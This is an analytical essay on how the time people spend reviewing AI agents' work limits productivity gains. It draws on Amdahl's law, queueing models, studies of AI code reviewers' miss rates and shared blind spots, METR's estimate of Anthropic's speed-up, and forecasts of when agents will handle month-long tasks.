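Researchers disagree about how much longer horizons are on benchmarks than in real work. Greenblatt estimated in the spring that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were still a third to a half as long as on METR's suite, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam put the ratio at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, at 80 percent success. The OpenAI figures imply a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October, about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. This favors Naam's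 estimate, but the comparison is uncertain because METR's programmers were slower and OpenAI's mix of tasks was changing.

Even Greenblatt's smaller gap implies that one agent's horizon can vary widely with the type of task. If its horizon is 20 times longer on easy-to-verify software than on METR's suite, and a half to a third as long on typical company tasks as on the suite, then it is 40 to 60 times longer on the software than on the company tasks.

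The same difference affects how much time users spend checking an agent's work. The agent is worth using on tasks far beyond its 50 percent horizon if a test suite reduces the checking ratio to 2 percent, but it wastes time even at that horizon if the ratio is 60 percent because a person has to judge the result. Benchmarks cover work that needs human judgment least, although progress on it would save people the most checking.

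## How far can AI raise output if people must review it?

If agents did all of a firm's work and people only reviewed it, review time would limit how much the firm could produce. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes to check an hour's worth of work can approve at most five hours' worth per hour, however many agents the firm runs.

This is a case of Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl about running programs on several processors at once. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

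$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

As s grows, S approaches 1/(1−f). If a tenth of the original working time can't be reduced, the whole job can get at most ten times faster.

When agents do everything except the review, each task still takes V hours of human time instead of L. Output per human hour can therefore rise at most by a factor of

$$\frac{L}{V}$$

If people review every result and only a share p pass, each usable result takes V/p hours of review, and the ceiling falls to pL/V. The ceiling is above 1 only when p exceeds V/L, which is the same break-even condition as before.

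The table shows the ceiling when every attempt succeeds, again assuming that a one-hour task takes 12 minutes to check.

| Task length | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 9.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 40 hours | 15 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 167 hours | 23 | 5 | 1.1 |

If half the attempts fail, every number in the table halves. People reviewing month-long tasks with a β of 1.3 would then produce about half as much as if they did the work themselves.

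Even pL/V is optimistic, because it assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last one, or that people can drop a failed task and pick another. If they have to do failed tasks by hand, a 50 percent success rate and a checking ratio of 20 percent multiply output by only 1.4. At that success rate, output could at most double, even if checking took no time.

### More agents or faster checks

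Suppose a task takes a person one hour to do, and checking it takes 12 minutes whether a person or an AI did it. Without AI, a firm spends 72 minutes of human time on the task. The table shows what happens when an agent does the work and a person only writes the instructions and checks the result.

| Writing instructions | Checking | Total | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 min | 12 min | 18 min | 4 times |
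| None | 12 min | 12 min | 6 times |
| 6 min | 6 min | 12 min | 6 times |
| None | 6 min | 6 min | 12 times |

The ceiling is 6 here instead of 5 because the firm was already paying for reviews. Halving the checking time helps as much as getting rid of the instructions.

Adding agents to produce more work doesn't raise output once the reviewers are fully occupied. Ten reviewers who work 1,600 hours a month between them can check 8,000 results at 12 minutes each, whether the agents produce 8,000 or eight million. If each check took six minutes, they could check 16,000. Cheap AI labor therefore raises this limit only if the firm uses it to make checking faster, for example by having agents write better tests.

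### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that ran into this problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used AI and how much.

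Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and took around nine months to double. Because developers chose when to start, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

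The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
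| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that got a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so the average reviewer commented on roughly as many as before. Almost all the remaining growth came from pull requests that people approved without comment or didn't review. If the company had required comments on 39 percent of pull requests, the original share, and reviewers had kept the same pace, volume could have grown only 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. A missing comment doesn't prove that a reviewer skimmed the code, though.

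The drop in human review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that developers merged changed little, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But merge rates are weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and the records don't cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain in two years.

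The company's spending also suggests that adding AI labor has diminishing returns. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The researchers regard the company as close to an ideal case, so most firms would probably gain less.

### Code written and software released

Merged code still has to become a finished product, and autonomous agents have increased coding much more than releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents. According to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), autonomous agents led to 741 percent more lines of code but only 20 percent more releases. MIT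 Sloan's later summary of the research gives up to 180 percent more coding activity and 30 percent more releases.

These figures don't confirm that review is the bottleneck, although Hyrax, a software vendor, says they do. AI-written code may be longer than it needs to be, and one release can contain more new features than another. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* lists other things that hold up a release, including product decisions, compliance and infrastructure. Dubach, in a personal blog, puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work of developing software. By Amdahl's formula, doubling the speed of that part would raise output by 14 to 21 percent, and making it instant would raise output by 33 to 54 percent. We would therefore expect only a small rise in releases even if reviews took no time.

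Chen and Stratton (2026) also reportedly found that people produced about 30 percent more code with no significant rise in completed software. Average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, likewise describes reviewing as the next bottleneck.

### Waiting for a review

Most of those ten days must be waiting, since reading a pull request takes far less time. A later post by Hyrax (2026) cites data from LinearB, which sells tools for tracking software teams. Changes took a median of seven days to go from first commit to users, including four days in review. Agents' pull requests waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to start, compared with 201 minutes for those that people wrote without AI.

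Waiting times can rise a lot even if each review takes as long as before. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and pull requests arriving at random, the average time from submission to approval is

$$T = \frac{t}{1-u}$$

where t is the working time per review and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. If each review takes an hour and the reviewer is busy 70 percent of the time, a pull request takes 3.3 hours on average. At 80 percent it takes five hours, and at 95 percent it takes 20. Going from 70 to 80 percent means only a seventh more work, but it makes the average time 50 percent longer, which is about the increase that Chen and Stratton reportedly found.

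Longer delays suggest that reviewers have little time to spare, but they don't show that the checking cost V has risen or that output per hour has fallen. As u approaches 100 percent, the queue grows without limit, and the firm has to add reviewers, review less or slow down.

AI-written code may also take more work to review. At the company that doubled its pull requests, those labeled as AI-written got 9 percent more human comments than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. They also took 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging, though they didn't go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds. Neither comparison measured hours spent reviewing. If those hours also rose by around 10 percent, a ceiling of 5 would fall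 to about 4.5, a much smaller change than the delays suggest.

### Why the ceiling isn't fixed

Managers can move people from writing code to reviewing it. In the 72-minute example, people spend a sixth of their time on reviews before the firm adopts AI. If that share stays the same, output can't rise because nobody has time to review the extra work. Output reaches the ceiling of six times its original level only if everyone reviews full time. Moving staff to reviews gets a firm closer to that ceiling but doesn't raise it. Also, not every programmer knows the code well enough to judge other people's changes.

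AI can raise output further if people lower the standard of review, and many projects seem to have done this without planning to. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for work written by people alone.

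*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at the open-source projects of 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The rate falls below 30 percent for "fleet operators", who are apparently people running many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the difference.

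A more careful approach is to review only the risky work. If people check a share r of the results, the ceiling rises to L/(rV), so checking a quarter of them raises it from 5 to 20. The firm then has to pay for failures in the work nobody checked. Suppose these happen 5 percent of the time and each takes four hours to deal with. For a one-hour task, the average human time is

$$0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.05 \times 4 = 0.2 \text{ hours}$$

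which is the same 12 minutes it takes to check everything. If only 1 percent of the unchecked results fail, the average falls to about five minutes and output can rise 12.5-fold. The gain depends on how well the firm can tell in advance which results are safe.

The harm a failure does also varies greatly. Osmani contrasts a solo developer whose program has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The developer can reasonably skip most reviews, but the team probably can't, because a bad change could affect many users.

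### Gustafson's reply

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more computing power usually solve bigger problems instead of solving the same problem faster. Suppose a job runs on N processors, and the part that only one processor can do takes up a fraction g of the running time. A single processor would need

$$N - g(N-1)$$

times as long for the whole job. With 100 processors and g at 10 percent, this gives a speedup of 90. Amdahl's formula gives only 9.2 if that part takes 10 percent of the time on a single processor. The two results don't conflict. Amdahl kept the size of the job fixed, while Gustafson let it grow and assumed that the part that can't be shared stays the same size.

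For review, Gustafson's assumption means that checking takes the same time however big the project is, so β is 0. A firm can then raise output per reviewer as much as it likes by giving agents bigger projects. More generally, if a one-hour task takes 12 minutes to check, the ceiling is

$$\frac{L}{V} = 5L^{1-\beta}$$

with L in hours. Gustafson's reply therefore works only if β is below 1. With a β of 1.3, bigger projects lower the ceiling, so a firm would do better to give agents many small jobs.

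Instead of taking on bigger projects, firms can also have agents build prototypes, one-off scripts and internal tools, which need little review because mistakes in them do little harm. At the company with the pull request target, developers who adopted AI produced 44 percent more in newer projects but 12 percent more in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the difference in gains may not be due to how much review they needed.

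However, the extra work may be worth much less. In a May 2026 survey on AI use, METR asked separately about speed and value, partly because people use AI for additional tasks that it does well but that weren't worth doing before. Thomas Kwa offers this as one explanation for an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic merges, in a note for METR (2026). He suggests that AI might speed up writing low-stakes code more than 20-fold, but that such code may be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code. At a 20-fold speedup, an hour spent on it would produce one to four times as much value as an hour of ordinary coding.

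Kwa also considers the case where coding and other work must grow in fixed proportions. If the other work took half of people's time before AI, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise means people must now be spending much less time on other work, including review, for each line of code. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and the extra length of AI-written code could account for part of the rise.

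### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This estimate comes from the closest look so far at how much agents speed up a whole organization. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews.

The main evidence is that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and METR is confident that faster growth in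 training compute isn't the cause.

Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported far larger gains, saying they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Under Amdahl's formula, this is consistent with a twofold speed-up of the whole company if 55 percent of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change. But Infobae reports that METR considers the employees' answers very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort.

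Even if the 45 percent is right, it could be anything from reviewing results to waiting for experiments. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. That list, as Mowshowitz quotes it, doesn't include human review, and he says Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also says it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its current one.

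The redactions cover much more than bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it could help others go faster.

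The public version therefore can't show whether review is holding Anthropic back. But Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June that writing code rarely slows her team down anymore and that verification, code review and security have become the bottlenecks, according to O'Reilly. She was describing product development, while METR was measuring progress on benchmarks, where a program can do much of the checking, so both could be right.

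A twofold speed-up is also too small to show which value of β is right. Research depends on computing power as well as people, and Kwa guesses that researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double its overall speed. If they reviewed everything, the average checking ratio would have to be below 29 percent. If checking a one-hour task takes 12 minutes, the ratio stays below that at any task length when β is 1 or less. When β is 1.3, it stays below 29 percent only for tasks of up to about three hours, which could still be most of what researchers give to agents.

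## Can AI reviewers take over the checking of long tasks?

AI reviewers can do part of the checking, but those tested so far miss too many faults to approve long tasks alone. If one model could reliably check another's work, the checking cost V would become a computing bill, and people wouldn't have to spend more hours checking as tasks got longer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that coding agents review code as well as write it, arguing that human reviewers can't keep up with them and are bad at finding deep errors.

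An AI reviewer can choose the best of several attempts, find faults for a person to judge, or approve work with no person involved. Choosing the best attempt raises the success rate, but a person still has to check it. Finding faults may shorten that check. Only approving work without a person eliminates the hours people spend checking, and it is safe only if you know how often the reviewer is wrong.

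### Choosing among ten attempts

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, describe a system from October 2026 that starts with ten attempts at the same task. The tasks are mostly office work, such as legal memos and financial spreadsheets, with no tests for the agent to run. The model that made the attempts also checks them, in three steps:

1. One copy of the model looks for claims on which the attempts differ. It then opens the source file or repeats the calculation that should settle each one.
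2. A second copy, working separately, tries to refute the claims that all ten attempts share and looks for requirements that all of them missed.
3. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it. It delivers the result with a record of what the other two checked, what they found and what remains unsettled.

In a simplified example, three attempts state a company's revenue. Two give 100 million dollars, from a draft report, and one gives 120 million dollars, from the final report. The first copy finds that the final report replaced the draft, and the second finds that the currency should be euros. A majority vote would have got both the number and the currency wrong.

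Voting among attempts is unreliable in real tasks too. When ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34 percent of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74 percent of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47 percent.

VeriHarness raised the average score on five benchmarks from 47 by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 50 by 6.4 points for Opus 4.8. When it only chose among ten attempts, without correcting them, the gains were 4.4 and 4.1 points. Always choosing the best attempt would have gained 15.5 and 13.5 points, so choosing alone achieved less than a third of the possible improvement. On the APEX-Agents benchmark, choosing gained 0.6 points when all ten of Opus's attempts gave the same answer.

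The checks cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, or about three times as much with corrections. The ten attempts add roughly $4 each, based on the more than $100,000 that Zhang, Han and colleagues spent on about 26,000 attempts. The whole process costs very roughly $50 per task, the same as 20 minutes of a person's time at $150 an hour.

With VeriHarness, Opus's success rate on APEX-Agents rose from 35.8 to 47.5 percent, the largest gain on any benchmark. If these were 12-hour tasks that took 2.4 hours to check, someone who checked each result and redid the failures by hand would spend 8.7 hours per task instead of 10.1. They would still have to check every result, because more than half would be unusable and VeriHarness doesn't score single attempts, so it can't identify the failures.

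The record might shorten the check, since the user could start with the unsettled claims. But the settled claims can also be wrong. In about 70 percent of the shared errors that the second copy let through, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result and missed a mistake in a later step.

Even a small model can learn to choose among several attempts at a task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes. Using its choices raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6 to 78 percent on SWE-bench.

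### More critics, smaller gains

A critic can also send its findings back to the agent, which then fixes the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 17 ways of organizing such checks for seven coding models. (A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.) In the best designs, a separate, cheap model read the task, examined the work and ran its own tests. This raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 6 to 10 points and total cost by 13 to 25 percent. Asking agents to recheck their own work before finishing raised accuracy less, and the designs that rejected the agent's first claim to be finished cost about 50 to 75 percent more than no check.

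The table shows what happened on Terminal-Bench with more critics or more rounds of review.

| Review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8% |
| One critic, one round | 62.7% |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% |

The first review removed about 14 percent of the failures. If each further round had removed the same share of the remaining failures, four rounds would have brought accuracy to 76 percent. Accuracy may have fallen short because later reviews mostly miss the same faults as the first, or because the agent can't fix what the critic finds or runs out of time. The set had only 31 tasks, so the half-point difference between two rounds and four could be chance.

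Four critics cost only a third more in total than one, so money isn't the obstacle. But buying more reviews of the same kind probably won't raise accuracy from 66 percent to the 95 percent a firm might need.

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, found that checking a single model output can cost up to 53 times as much as producing it, and take up to 29 times as long. Spending more on checks didn't always improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. They also planted faults at different steps of over 100 workflows to see where checks matter most. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle. The workflows were for short problems, so middle steps may matter more in a month-long project.

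### Finding faults for a person

AI reviewers often miss known faults in code. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested eight AI review agents and found that the strongest detected about a third of known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1 percent. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites other benchmarks in which single tools found 20 to 32 percent of the problems and four tools together found 41.5 percent. But it also cites one in which the best tool found 73 to 77 percent, so the detection rate depends heavily on which faults a benchmark includes.

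The paper's own experiment tested three AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. The reviewers raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the concerns people had raised. They did best at spotting outdated instructions, which they could compare with the code, and missed problems that required knowledge the developers had never written down. A month-long project involves many decisions that depend on such knowledge.

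False alarms also take up human time. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* reports that around 5 percent of comments are correct in one benchmark when AI reviewers try to find as much as possible, compared with around 75 percent for one industrial tool. If a person needs two minutes to judge each comment, finding one real fault takes 40 minutes on average in the first case and under three minutes in the second.

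AI reviewers can still help people check work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics caught more bugs than people working alone. The critics also invented bugs, but a person working with a critic invented fewer than the critic alone. This help makes a check more thorough, but not necessarily shorter. As with highlighted words in translation, people save reading time only if they can trust that the unflagged parts are sound, and they can't if the AI misses two-thirds of the defects.

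### Approving work without a person

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and an AI reviewer catches 90 percent of the bad results and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 100 results, it accepts 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 10 percent of the accepted work is bad. In general, if p is the agent's success rate, m the share of bad results the reviewer misses and f the share of good results it rejects, the bad share of accepted work is

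$$\frac{(1-p)\,m}{(1-p)\,m + p\,(1-f)}$$

To get this down to 1 percent at the same success rate, the reviewer would have to catch about 99 percent of the bad results.

Whether 10 percent is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed faults do. Replacing a perfect human reviewer with this AI saves the 2.4 hours it takes to check a 12-hour task, but 5 percent of all tasks are then delivered with a fault. The firm loses time overall if an average fault takes more than 48 hours to deal with.

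Measured error rates are much worse than in this example. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, accepted 47 percent of the wrong patches at its default effort setting and 45 percent at high effort. It rejected only 6 percent of the good ones. Each review took less than a minute and cost about 10 cents.

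The next table applies the default-effort rates to the agent from the earlier example, which has a 12-hour horizon. It assumes the reviewer does equally well at every task length.

| Task length | Bad without review | Bad after a review that catches 90% | Bad after review at Opus 5.5's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 1% | 6% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 60 hours | 80% | 31% | 67% |
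| 167 hours | 91% | 52% | 83% |

The same AI reviewer can be good enough for one-hour tasks and nearly useless for month-long ones, because the longer tasks produce many more bad results and so more of them get past it.

The Django figures may understate how well AI reviewers perform. Tests had already removed the obvious failures, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the other 23. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software includes an AI review step, so they had no obvious reason to want a bad result.

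The reviewers were better at finding defects than at rejecting the patches that contained them. Across all three models and three effort settings, they rejected wrong patches 41 percent of the time, but their comments at least partly described the defect 69 percent of the time. A person who read the comments on accepted patches would therefore have caught some of the defects.

*The End of Code Review* is right that human reviewers also miss a lot, especially when they skim. An AI reviewer only has to do better than the person it would replace. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give both the same work and compare what they miss.

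### Do AI reviewers get worse on longer work?

AI reviewers seem to struggle with long tasks, at least when they have to find where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in an agent's run. The highest accuracy was 27 percent on coding tasks and 32 percent on computer tasks, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed, but every model either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones. The last step looked fine in 84 percent of failed runs, so it offered little help.

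*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar decline. On the longest quarter of runs, models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error and 4 to 13 points less accurate at judging individual steps.

In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), by contrast, models that only judged whether a run had succeeded were more accurate on longer runs. This was mostly because an agent that took many steps had usually drifted far from its goal, which made the failure easy to see. That advantage should shrink as agents get better at long tasks. The models also did worse when they were weaker than the agent they were judging.

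All three studies measure length in an agent's steps instead of human hours. The coding and computer runs that Rahman and colleagues collected averaged around 30 steps, so they are weak evidence about month-long tasks. But even a moderate decline in the share of bad results a reviewer catches would matter. If the reviewer in the table caught 70 percent of bad results on 60-hour tasks instead of 90 percent, the share of bad work among the results it accepted would rise from 31 to 57 percent.

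### Shared blind spots

A second AI reviewer helps much less if it misses the same faults as the first. Two reviewers that each miss 10 percent of faults will together miss 1 percent if their misses are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss exactly the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are closer to the second case, because they were trained on the same data. Without a separate specification, a reviewer has only the code to judge by, so it can't check whether the code does what the user wanted.

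In the Django experiment, Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort and didn't change any of its verdicts. Adding a different model helped a little. Opus at its default setting rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27, and at least one of them rejected 34. If their misses had been independent, that total would have been about 42. Some of the shared misses may be patches that are hard for any reviewer to judge, or that weren't really wrong.

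Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

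Models from different companies can share blind spots too. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Errors were more alike among more accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

A model can still catch many of its own mistakes if someone asks it to look for them. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws, and they recognized 79 percent as vulnerable. But all 89 had flaws, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100 percent.

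### What firms do now

Many firms already use AI reviewers, but few have given up human review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November survey by LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47 percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code.

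In the survey, 74 percent of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms but not the faults the reviewer missed. To find those, a firm has to track the defects that reach its users, and only 22 percent said theirs does. CodeRabbit's chief executive says most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review, but the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who skips review on a risky change loses the option to skip it, and people check all of that engineer's work until their record improves.

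Most firms therefore don't know the error rates they would need before letting an AI approve work alone. The AI reviewer's scores don't provide those rates either. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that when people use a model's scores to accept or reject an agent's work, they have no guarantee of how often the decision will be wrong.

People can measure the error rate by checking a sample of accepted results, but this takes a lot of time for long tasks. Showing that fewer than 1 percent are bad takes about 300 checks with no faults found. If checking takes 20 percent as long as the task, that is 60 hours for one-hour tasks and about 10,000 hours, or five working years, for month-long ones. A firm that delegates many thousands of such tasks could spare that time, but it would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the agent or the reviewer.

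## What does checking cost do to forecasts of month-long tasks?

Most forecasts of when an agent will do a month's work by itself ignore the time it takes to check that work. Including it might push the forecast date back by less than a year, or it might mean that handing over a whole month's work never saves much time. The result depends mainly on whether checking time grows faster than task length.

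### Extrapolating to a month

Forecasters usually start from a 50 percent horizon and assume that it will keep doubling at a steady pace. If the horizon is h₀ hours today and doubles every D months, the number of months until it reaches a working month of 167 hours is

$$D \log_2\left(\frac{167}{h_0}\right)$$

Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. If a week is 40 hours, a month is just over two doublings away, so at 3.6 months per doubling the horizon reaches a month in April 2027. Starting from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives almost the same date.

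| Starting point | Doubling time | 50 percent horizon reaches a month |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend | 6 to 7 months | 2030 |
| 5 hours in February 2026 | 7 months | January 2029 |
| 40 hours in September 2026 | 7 months | November 2027 |
| 40 hours in September 2026 | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 2 h 13 min in October 2026 | 5 months | Mid-2029 |

Kwa, at METR, gives the 2030 date, and the formula gives the others.

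The January 2029 estimate dates from early 2026. It starts from five hours and counts a month as 160 hours, which is five doublings. The starting point was soon out of date because Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Starting from 12 hours with the same seven-month doubling time brings the estimate forward to April 2028, and using the faster recent pace brings it to spring 2027.

The estimate also assumes that success follows Hamilton's curve with an exponent of 0.7, and that the exponent won't improve until somebody builds models that can learn during a task. These assumptions don't affect the date for even odds, but they do affect the dates for other success rates, such as 10 percent in July 2027 and 25 percent in March 2028. Zhao shows, however, that whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on can't be inferred from the curve's shape. It can be inferred from repeated runs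 of the same task, but only under further assumptions, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and Zhao says the data verify none of these assumptions.

The choice of doubling time matters more. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year (one doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing. According to Faisal, METR's November update did not yet show a slowdown.

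Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a working week, it reached the top of her range almost four months before the end of the year. Still, a long horizon doesn't imply reliability. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

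The forecast dates are much later when they are based on real work. OpenAI's success rates imply a 50 percent horizon that doubles every five months and reaches a month in mid-2029. The implied 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October 2026, and at that pace it would reach a month in about 2041. The 2041 date is not a credible forecast, because it extends a small change in two uncertain numbers over 14 years. But the gap between the two dates shows how much a forecast can depend on the required success rate.

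### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Some of the most influential forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. They concern a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

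In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He says he disagrees with the AI Futures Project, which apparently considers it more likely than not.

The group's original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much progress an Automated Coder would require, so the forecasts partly depend on the same chart. Kwa warns that the result is very sensitive to how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. Changing that one parameter can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

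A 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks wouldn't be enough for this milestone, because a company without software engineers would have nobody with the skills to tell which half of the results were good. It would need either much higher reliability or checks that work without engineers.

### A delay or a ceiling

If horizons are seven times shorter when people judge the work, as METR estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this factor stays constant, month-long tasks arrive 2.8 doublings later. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of about 10 months, which moves the April 2027 date to February 2028. At seven months per doubling, the delay is about 20 months.

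Even a huge gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work causes only a moderate delay if it stays constant. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100. He points out that under exponential growth, a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings, or about two years. His main objection is that the gap is growing. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months while horizons on real work double every five months, the gap widens by a factor of about 3.6 every two years.

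Checking time has a different effect when it grows faster than the task. The table shows how the usable horizon changes as agents improve. As before, it assumes that a one-hour task takes 12 minutes to check and that the 80 percent horizon is one fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured β for agents' work.

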